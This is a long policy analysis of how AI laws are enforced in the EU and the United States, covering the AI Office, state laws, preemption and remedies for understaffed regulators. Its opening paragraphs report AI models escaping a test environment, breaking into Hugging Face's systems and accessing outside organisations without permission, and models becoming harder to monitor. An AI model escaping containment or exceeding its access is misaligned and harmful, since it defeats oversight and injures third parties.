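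One of those incidents came in July, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for businesses that build on a model and find its documentation or security inadequate, and for whistleblowers.

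The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By early October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

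Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives more detail, summarising a report by the broadcaster Euronews. One request concerned the Hugging Face break-in, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The Office had first found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November it asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

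Several rounds of questions within four months is fast compared with the Irish data protection authority's early record, but asking questions takes much less technical skill than checking the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The newsletter also reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Nothing the Office has made public so far shows whether its 36 evaluators could find something that a company had missed or left out.

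The law may also limit the Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Bot Mutiny report that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The difficulty is presumably that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, while the OpenAI models escaped during testing. If the Act does not cover such incidents, a company could avoid the AI Office's oversight of its riskiest work by keeping a model in-house and outside the EU, even if the Office had more staff.

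### Which routes to a weaker enforcer remain open

There is no evidence yet on how companies respond to the high-risk rules, because the main duties do not begin until December 2027. For now, the text of the law supports only predictions about which routes companies might use. How companies have behaved in Texas patent cases or with medical certifiers makes some of these predictions more likely, but it is not evidence about AI.

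**Moving the company.** A company that makes a hiring tool gains little by moving to a country with a weak authority, because authorities in the other 26 countries can still act in their own markets. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models wherever their European offices are. The Act therefore works like the rule in the earlier two-country example under which a company that moves wastes €0.3 million.

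Two gaps remain. An authority that needs records from a maker in another country may depend on the authority there, which could delay the case if it is slow. A company can also still sell its careless version only in countries with weak authorities. Sharing bans would not help much there, because no strong authority would have that version on its own market.

Under the earlier rule, the AI Office supervised systems whose model and product came from the same provider, so a company might have avoided its supervision by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary and arguing that the two were different providers. The amendments treat companies in the same group as one provider. A company could still license its model to an independent partner, whose products would answer to the national authorities. Some companies might prefer that, because 27 understaffed authorities could be easier to deal with than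 the AI Office, while others would much rather avoid dealing with 27 authorities.

Makers can still choose their certifier for AI products that need outside certification, which include some biometric systems and AI in products that already need a certificate, such as many medical devices. As with breast implants, the maker can generally pick a notified body in any EU country, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. That body's competence depends on the national authority that approved it, so one lenient authority could lower the standard for all 27 countries.

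The amendments narrow the choice in two ways. A certifier now has to apply for approval for particular kinds of AI, with separate codes for systems that process images, for instance, and for generative AI. For high-risk systems under the AI Office, the Commission assigns the certification to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, so the company no longer simply picks its own examiner. (It does still pay the fee.)

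Another change temporarily increases the risk. Certifiers approved under existing product laws may assess the AI in those products before they are approved under the AI Act, provided authorities have already checked their independence and competence under the product laws. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur describes a plan to extend existing certifiers' remit to AI when they apply. Using existing certifiers avoids queues like those that followed the tightening of medical device rules, but a certifier with twenty years' experience of hip implants may know very little about machine learning.

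For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the maker assesses its own system and needs no outside certifier. Makers therefore can't seek out a lenient certifier in those cases, but there is also no independent check before sale, which leaves more problems for the market surveillance authority to find.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every EU country must have a sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, and other EU countries must recognise its participation.

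Sandboxes are probably the most open of the routes. A start-up could apply to the country with the friendliest staff, receive a favourable report and show it to authorities elsewhere, which have to take it into account. The Commission is to adopt common rules for sandboxes, which should limit the differences, but the rules cannot ensure that each sandbox has staff who would notice, for example, that test data contain almost no applicants over fifty. A company might also choose the most capable sandbox because it values good advice from an engineer more than an easy report.

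The amendments also let countries decide whether companies may test high-risk AI in real conditions in vehicles, aircraft and, since July, machinery. Each country that allows this writes its own framework and must send it to the Commission first. Governments that want the trials know that companies will compare these frameworks when deciding where to run them.

A company usually cannot choose between a country's financial supervisor and its general AI authority. A bank's credit-scoring system goes to the financial supervisor because of what it does, and its hiring software generally goes to another authority. The company has some influence over whether its system counts as high-risk, which may matter more than which authority regulates it.

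Under the amended definition, AI in a product can count as a safety component either because its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, or because its failure would endanger people. A maker could try to avoid the first criterion by describing a feature that slows a machine when someone comes near as a way of saving energy. The feature could still meet the second, but an authority would have to show that its failure would endanger people, which requires a test bench and an engineer who can make it fail.

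## The United States: state and federal enforcers

Unlike the EU, the United States has no general AI law. Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, posted without consent. Otherwise, federal agencies apply older laws to AI, and state attorneys general are the main enforcers of the states' own AI laws.

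### Old federal laws applied to AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a 1914 statute. A company that exaggerates its product's accuracy deceives its customers whether or not the product uses AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to hiring software.

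Some people think these laws are enough. In September 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said of new AI laws that "we don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). The law professor Gregory Dickinson defends this view more fully in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that courts can extend general principles on fraud and harm one case at a time.

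Under general law, a company usually has no duty to tell people that software scored them, or to keep a record of which version did so. The enforcer has to discover the practice and then assemble the technical evidence from whatever the company happened to save. Enforcing these older laws therefore takes more technical capacity than enforcing a statute that makes companies keep records, even though harm is easier to judge after it happens than to predict.

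### The laws in four states

| | What the law covers | In force | Who enforces it | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | Attorney general | Only whistleblowers |
| California | Automated decisions, under privacy law | January 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general | No |
| California | Companion chatbots | January 2026 | Mainly the people harmed | Yes |
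| New York | Safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models | January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | No |
| Colorado | Automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | January 2027 | Attorney general only | No new right to sue |
| Texas | Intentional discrimination and some other harmful uses | January 2026 | Attorney general only | No |

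Illinois's legislature also passed a law on advanced models in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that the stricter state proposals on such models failed and that the proposals that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does.

How much technical skill an enforcer needs depends on what it must prove. In Texas, a statistical gap between groups is not enough to prove discrimination. If Texas sued the CV-scoring company, the paired-CV test could show that the software marked down career breaks, but the state would still need evidence that somebody intended to discriminate. That evidence is more likely to be in e-mails than in the model, so a good litigator might be more useful than an engineer.

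Colorado's law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, concentrates on disclosure. An employer must give notice that it uses hiring software. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain what part the software played and how to request the software's name, version number and the kinds of data it used. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", ask a person to reconsider. Developers and employers must keep records for three years, and developers' records must include version histories.

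Checking whether an employer sent a notice takes little technical skill. But the law applies only if the software's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision, which can be harder to establish. If recruiters opened 60 of 400 CVs in exactly the order the software ranked them, the log would be enough to establish this. If they say they only glanced at the scores, someone has to compare the scores with the decisions.

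California's rules on automated decisions are easier to avoid than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only where the software substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado covers organisations of any size, including non-profits. A Californian employer can avoid the rules by having a trained person review the results, if that person has the authority to change them and really considers the evidence. If a reviewer spends only nine seconds on each applicant, the privacy agency will find out only if it obtains the logs.

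### Two days a week for a year

In *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, a budget analysis by the Colorado legislature's non-partisan staff, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) put the direct appropriation for enforcement at $46,190 and 0.4 of a post for one financial year, and nothing for the next. This funds one lawyer for about two days a week to write the rules. The attorney general will then handle complaints alongside other consumer cases. The analysts assumed that companies "will abide by the law" and that the courts would see very few new cases.

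The first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post. *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) attributes the cut to new information from the attorney general's own department, so legislators did not simply impose it on an unwilling agency. The office can also do more than the appropriation suggests, since it already has consumer protection lawyers and has enforced the state's privacy law since 2023. But the appropriation includes no money for an engineer or for testing. The office is also writing rules for a new chatbot safety law, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and report to the office every year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

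Colorado can fine a company up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 it normally has to offer 60 days to fix the problem first. In the earlier deterrence model, this makes the fine for a first breach zero, however likely the state is to catch it, unless the attorney general can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that cares only about money could therefore wait for a notice before complying. Texas also gives companies 60 days, and its rule has no end date. These notices can still work well for companies that misunderstood the rules, and they cost the state much less than a lawsuit.

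The attorney general has also said that he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, finds this too vague to rely on. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a delay of at least a year after the final rules, or for those rules to include the promise. The complaint has some merit, because a company that complies early takes on costs that its competitors may postpone without penalty.

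From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has filed, how many chances to fix a problem he has offered, and how many companies missed the deadline for fixing it. This would be the best record of AI enforcement in any state, but the duty expires with the cure period in 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports.

### Which states can investigate

The largest states have the most capacity. New York's attorney general employs data scientists in a research department as well as lawyers who specialise in the internet. In 2024 Texas set up a privacy team that it expected to become the largest in any state. Most attorneys general probably have nothing similar, and in a small state the lawyer who handles an AI complaint may also handle complaints about car dealers and telephone scams.

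California has gone furthest, with a regulator that deals only with privacy. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 and guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so the legislature cannot easily cut its budget. In 2025 the agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. Both cases dealt partly with whether customers could easily refuse the sale of their data, which an investigator can check from an ordinary browser. The rules on automated decisions will require harder checks, and the agency has no record of enforcing them yet.

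A state can hire outside counsel when it lacks staff. Texas used private law firms in the case it filed against Meta in 2022 for running face recognition on users' photographs, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. It was the first case Texas had brought under a law dating from 2009. The face recognition had been public knowledge for years, so a shortage of engineers probably had little to do with the state's delay in using the law.

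Private firms usually work for a share of the proceeds, which affects the cases they will take. For example, a firm that spent $2 million on experts and staff in return for 20% of the state's winnings would need the state to win $10 million, the maximum penalty for 500 violations in Colorado, to break even. On those terms, a firm would sue a social network but not a logistics company that rejected 600 women.

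States can also act together, which lets an office without specialists benefit from another's. In 2023, for example, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court over its effects on children. A small state that joins such a case needs to contribute little more than a lawyer's time to follow it, and any settlement usually covers the state's residents. But the larger states do most of the work and choose the target, so a product sold mainly in two small states is unlikely to become a multistate case. Attorneys general also write AI companies joint letters, which require no technical capacity and sometimes have more than 40 signatures.

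### Three cases and the work behind them

In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised that its product produced severe hallucinations fewer than once in 100,000 summaries, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

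A tester would need to read about 300,000 summaries and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below one in 100,000. Disproving the claim could take far fewer. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 summaries would contain about five errors, while the advertised rate implied almost none. The enforcer needs someone who understands this difference, and clinicians to read the summaries.

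The FTC's 2025 case against Workado was simpler. The company claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but in testing on general text it was 53% accurate, little better than chance. Anyone with samples of human and AI-written text could run that test without the company's help. The resulting order barred unsupported claims but imposed no fine.

Massachusetts took on a harder problem in its case against the student lender Earnest, which paid $2.5 million in 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested for this. Earnest denied the allegations. To find such a problem, an investigator would have to obtain the list of variables, understand how each one affected the score and recognise that a college can stand in for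 race. Massachusetts had no special AI law and used its existing consumer protection and lending law, which gives Dickinson's view some support.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no judge examined the technical evidence.

### Fewer federal staff

The FTC created an Office of Technology in 2023 so that its lawyers could work with engineers and data scientists. In May 2025 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he planned to cut its staff to about 1,100, from roughly 1,300 at the start of that financial year. Those totals include merger lawyers and economists, so they do not show how many technologists remain. Meanwhile, the Take It Down Act has given the agency another duty.

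Cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lending, were deeper. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 staff, and employees' unions challenged the dismissals in court.

Federal priorities changed at the same time, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of skill. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group and don't require proof of intent. Most claims about biased hiring software are of this kind, and the order would have stopped them even at an agency with ample technical staff. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

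The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models, but it relies on companies to lend them voluntarily and cannot fine anyone. Congress made up to $10 million available for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2024, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million. The Trump administration renamed the U.S. institute in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security and helping industry. CAISI could provide expertise to the enforcers, but the FTC would have to ask for help and CAISI would have to spare the staff.

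The Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force is also the department's main link to a White House group on superintelligence. Coordination may help prosecutors share what they know, but it does not by itself add staff who can test a model.

### The dispute over state laws

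Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article by the privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators had opposed it.

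The president then tried to do something similar by executive order. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. California had the most to lose because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

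Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) objected that an executive order cannot block a state law. That is correct, because an order directs federal officials, and only Congress or a court can displace a state statute. The threat of lawsuits and lost money can still discourage a small state, but six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

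The FTC also issued a proposed policy statement in July 2026. Under it, companies that "alter or steer" a model's output to satisfy laws such as Colorado's could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The reasoning is that customers expect the model's unaltered answer and receive one that a state has influenced. But every developer shapes its model's answers in training, so it is hard to say what the unaltered answer would have been. And since the end of *Chevron* deference, judges need not accept the FTC's reading of its own statute. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the proposal singled out a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

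Elon Musk's company xAI challenged that law in court in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case in support of xAI. On 27 April a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing the rules and the court had ruled on xAI's case. In May the legislature repealed the law and replaced it with the narrower one described above. The law firm McDermott, in its analysis *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, expected xAI and the department to challenge the replacement too. The new law may therefore not take effect in January as scheduled.

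Minnesota faces a similar challenge to its ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the Justice Department backed xAI there too in August.

Only Congress could settle the question for the whole country, and it has several proposals before it:

- A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on how companies develop models for three years but leave laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models would be the main casualties. The draft would also write CAISI into law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.
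- The same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with national rules on developing and deploying advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- A Senate draft of September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

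None of these had become law by early December. Bills that do not pass lapse when the new Congress, under Democratic control, meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one product nationwide should not have to satisfy dozens of different laws. California's and Colorado's rules take effect on the same day, and they already differ on which software they cover. A developer can show different website notices in different states, but it can hardly train a different model for each. Capacity is another argument for preemption, because fifty states cannot all employ people who can evaluate the most advanced models, but one federal body might.

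The states reply that the federal government wants to remove their laws before it has anything to replace them with. Not all of them object to federal rules. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September to create a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

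### Preemption by an enforcer that is short of staff

Suppose a federal agency has a 5% chance of finding a fault in a product sold nationwide, and four well-equipped states each have a 10% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of the five finds it is about 38%. If Congress bars the states from acting, the chance falls to 5%. Doubling the federal agency's capacity might raise it to 10%.

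Mortgage lending provides a precedent. By 2004 many states had passed laws against abusive home loans. That January the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, declared that such laws did not apply to them, and it put little in their place. The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani later found that lending grew faster, and the bust afterwards was deeper, in places where national banks had a larger share of lending. The exemption changed both the rules and the enforcer, so the study cannot show how much a better-staffed federal supervisor would have helped.

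The June draft would probably do less damage than this, because it would not override the states' laws on the use of AI. No state has shown that it can evaluate an advanced model, so little testing would stop if the three laws on developers were overridden. The states would mainly lose the legal power to demand safety plans and incident reports, which matters if federal officials are unwilling to ask for them. Overriding the laws on use as well, as the Senate draft might, would be riskier, because state attorneys general already have cases involving hiring, lending and medical software, areas where the federal agencies have lost staff or changed their priorities.

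Congress could also make the rules uniform and leave many enforcers in place, as it did with children's online privacy. That federal law displaces inconsistent state laws but lets state attorneys general sue under the federal rules. Under a similar AI law, companies would have one set of duties to learn, but different courts would still interpret those duties differently, which is partly what companies are complaining about.

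### Whether a company can move away

As under the EU AI Act, a company gains little by moving from a strict state to a lenient one. Colorado's law protects job applicants who live in the state and anyone a company doing business there assesses for an opportunity in Colorado. An employer that moves its head office from Denver to Dallas still has to notify people who apply for jobs at its Denver warehouse. California's privacy law likewise protects Californians wherever the company is.

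Companies can also avoid a state's rules by refusing to serve its residents. When Colorado began requiring pay ranges in job adverts in 2021, some national employers advertised remote jobs that Colorado residents could not apply for. The state replied that the law still covered those adverts. Colorado has under 2% of the country's population, so companies lose little by excluding its residents, but California is so much larger that few companies could do the same there.

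A company can also comply only where it has to, for example by sending notices and offering human review in Colorado but not in a state that doesn't require them. A rejected applicant in the second state would have no right to either and no regulator to complain to.

xAI's lawsuits are probably a better guide to what a large company will do. It did not need to leave Colorado or Minnesota, since a successful challenge removes the law for every company at once. Defending such a case takes experienced lawyers for years, and Colorado's attorney general had by September already filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration since January 2025, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*. Lawyers who are defending the AI law in court are not available to enforce it.

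## Ways to make up for weak regulators

Colorado's budget for its AI law pays for part of one lawyer's time and no engineer, and many small authorities elsewhere are no better equipped. Without hiring engineers for every authority, governments can move the work to a stronger body, share specialists, pay outsiders or write rules that take less skill to enforce. Most of the evidence on whether these remedies work comes from banking and other older fields of regulation.

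### Moving supervision to the centre

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, which held about 82% of the area's banking assets. National authorities kept supervising the smaller banks. A joint team of ECB and national staff now supervises each large bank, usually under a leader from another country. Both groups of banks stayed under the same EU capital rules, so if they changed differently after the handover, the change of supervisor may be the reason.

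Before the ECB formally took over supervision of the large banks, it worked with the national supervisors to check the banks' loans against common definitions. They identified €136 billion more in bad loans than the banks had reported. Some of the difference came from looser national definitions.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that banks supervised by the ECB had to increase the capital they held against loans, compared with locally supervised banks lending to the same firms. Local supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the ECB ended this. However, the banks' risk models became less informative under central supervision. That could happen if a central team prefers standard estimates to a local bank's knowledge that, say, a family hotel has survived many bad seasons. The paper also reports that particularly risky business shifted after supervision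 of the larger banks tightened.

Other studies mostly agree that large banks became safer. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* followed 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and found that those under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national supervisors. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* used 15 official loan registers and found that central supervision reduced lending to risky firms and increased it to firms that were repaying their debts, especially among banks in financially stressed countries. Raunig and Sigmund, in *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks*, found higher returns at ECB-supervised banks and attributed them mainly to restored confidence. Supervision may not explain all of the improvement, because the ECB-supervised banks were larger than the others and were recovering from a crisis, and many had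 shrunk their balance sheets before the ECB took over.

In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios but left enforcement to national supervisors. Many banks raised their ratios partly by no longer subtracting certain items from what they counted as capital, and some national supervisors allowed this more than others.

This evidence is encouraging for centralisation but has little bearing on a shortage of engineers. National supervisors already knew how to assess a bank's loans, and many of the ECB's staff came from them. The ECB's main advantage was probably its distance from local banks and politicians, which helps more when regulators lack will than when they lack skill. A central AI enforcer would also benefit from distance, but it would still need technical staff, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit shows that centralising a task doesn't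 supply them.

### Sharing specialists

A laboratory that costs €3 million a year to run and can test 50 products a year is far too expensive for an authority with four products to test, because each test would cost €750,000. If a dozen authorities share the laboratory and use its full capacity, each test costs €60,000.

The EU AI Act provides for this kind of sharing. The Commission must designate EU facilities that can test AI systems at an authority's request. If a product poses a serious risk in more than one country, several authorities can investigate it together, with or without the Commission, and the AI Office helps coordinate them. National authorities can also consult the scientific panel.

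Sharing technical capacity tends to fail for practical reasons. When two authorities need the shared laboratory in the same month, one has to wait, and a large country may be better at getting its case tested first. Investigators also have to reconcile different national procedures. The EU's data protection authorities have been able to run joint operations since 2018 but have rarely done so. An authority has to suspect a fault before it can ask for a test, so a laboratory will not help one whose complaints sit unread in a general queue.

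### The insurance regulators' questionnaire

American insurance regulators are further along in sharing. They work at the state level and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The meeting papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) describe a common questionnaire on insurers' use of AI that twelve states have been testing since March: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their staff have met nearly every week to compare experiences.

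The questionnaire has four parts. The insurer first counts its AI systems in twelve areas of business, from marketing to reinsurance, and separates the models that directly affect consumers from those that could affect its own finances. A regulator who sees little risk can stop there. Otherwise the insurer describes how it governs AI, then details its high-risk models and the data they use.

This helps weak authorities know what to ask for, which is one of the steps where they struggle. An examiner in Rhode Island can send the same questions as one in California. But the insurer supplies the answers, and nobody runs its models to check them. A regulator may even let the insurer decide which systems are important enough to report, as long as the insurer explains its threshold.

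The published results so far are mostly improvements to the questionnaire, which NAIC now calls the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. According to the summary of changes, the new draft includes an explicit request for a list of the insurer's models, which earlier drafts only implied. It also adds a definition of AI agents and a question about how insurers make their models' decisions explainable. Insurers now count generalised linear models, a statistical method they have used for decades, separately from generative AI, so a regulator can see when a company's "AI" is mostly the older kind. NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting.

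Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators were going ahead with the pilot despite resistance from the industry. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately, which makes the answers hard to compare. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reports that trade groups wanted comparable results and feared duplicate requests from several states. The current draft lets a regulator accept an answer the company has already given another state. The insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff told Law Week Colorado, in *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, that regulators most want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". The pilot seems to be working as a way of learning, but nothing published so far addresses whether it leads to better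 enforcement.

It may also miss the states that most need help. The participating states volunteered (NAIC, 2026), and a commissioner had said at an earlier meeting that NAIC had no authority to make states join (minutes, NAIC, 2025). Insurance is a major industry in Connecticut, Iowa and Wisconsin, so their regulators probably had more expertise than average to begin with.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

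A regulator can also leave the checking to private specialists, who can pay engineers market salaries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify the developers of the most advanced models. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also points out that only a few companies build such models, so overseeing them would not require a huge expansion of the state.

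A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, as medical device manufacturers did with some notified bodies. Ball expects this, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The proposal also covers little of what hiring and lending rules cover, because its protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer law unless legislators added them.

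The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Industrial plants there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

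The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than evaluating an AI model. Still, all the changes would be simple to copy. Companies could pay into a fund, the regulator could assign the auditors, and a few engineers could repeat a sample of the audits. The Commission already assigns the certifier for systems under the AI Office, though the company pays the certifier. New York's law leaves both the choice and the payment to the employer.

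### Rules that need fewer experts

The skill needed to enforce a rule depends partly on how legislators write it. Suppose the authority described earlier, which has twelve specialists to oversee 200 products, has to protect applicants with career breaks from unfair CV-scoring software as part of its work. The law could impose a general duty or a fixed test.

| | General duty | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|
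| What the maker must do | Avoid unfairly disadvantaging people with career breaks | Score 2,000 pairs of CVs from a public agency before releasing each version, publish the average gap, and release the version only if the gap is at most 2 points out of 100 |
| What the authority must prove | That the software causes a disadvantage and that it is unfair | That the result is missing, false or above 2 points |
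| Work to check 200 such products | 1,200 specialist-weeks | 20 weeks for an ordinary official, and 10 specialist-weeks to rerun one test in 20 |

The table assumes six specialist-weeks for a full investigation, half a day to read a published result and a week to rerun a test. The twelve specialists could finish their share in less than a week under the fixed test, but would need more than two years under the general duty. Designing the test and defending the limit of 2 points still takes a good deal of expertise, but one agency can do that for every authority.

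A maker might publish a false result and hope that its test is not among those rerun. If cheating saves it €100,000 and the authority reruns 5% of the tests, the fine for a false result has to exceed €2 million for cheating to lose money on average. A maker could also tune its software to the 2,000 pairs. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Their software detected an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. To catch tuned software, an agency would need new pairs that no maker had seen. Software that passes a test about career breaks may still treat disabled applicants unfairly, so the general duty should stay in the law for cases that the test misses.

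Simple rules also go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Anyone with the developer's records can check this number. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that such thresholds lose their value when models improve by other means, such as by reasoning for longer when people use them. In August, Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at the insurer-rating firm AM Best, gave the insurance regulators an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute raised the amount of text a model could process in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). Performance improved by 59% with no further training, so the count of training operations would have stayed the same.

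Mandatory disclosure lets people outside the regulator detect some violations. An applicant who is notified that software scored her knows to complain, and a journalist can compare published audits. However, disclosure does little good if nobody looks for the companies that disclose nothing, which was the problem in New York.

Legislators can also move the burden of proof to the company. EU discrimination law already does this in part. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. For AI software, a law could treat missing test records as such a fact. But an authority unable to judge the company's proof may accept any thick report, while honest small firms pay for reports they did not need. Imsirovic suggested evidence that an examiner without engineering training could assess: a case in which a person overruled the system,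 or a change the company made after its monitoring found a problem. In his view, a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence.

Regulators can charge companies fees to pay for the specialists they still need. The ECB charges banks for their supervision, and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can charge a very large platform up to 0.05% of its yearly worldwide profit. A company with a yearly profit of €60 billion would pay at most €30 million, enough for 200 staff at €150,000 each. Fees cause problems when companies can choose their regulator, because a regulator loses a company's fees when the company leaves. The American agency that Countrywide switched to before the financial crisis had this weakness. Charging every company that sells in a territory, whichever body supervises it, avoids the problem.

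### AI tools and sandboxes

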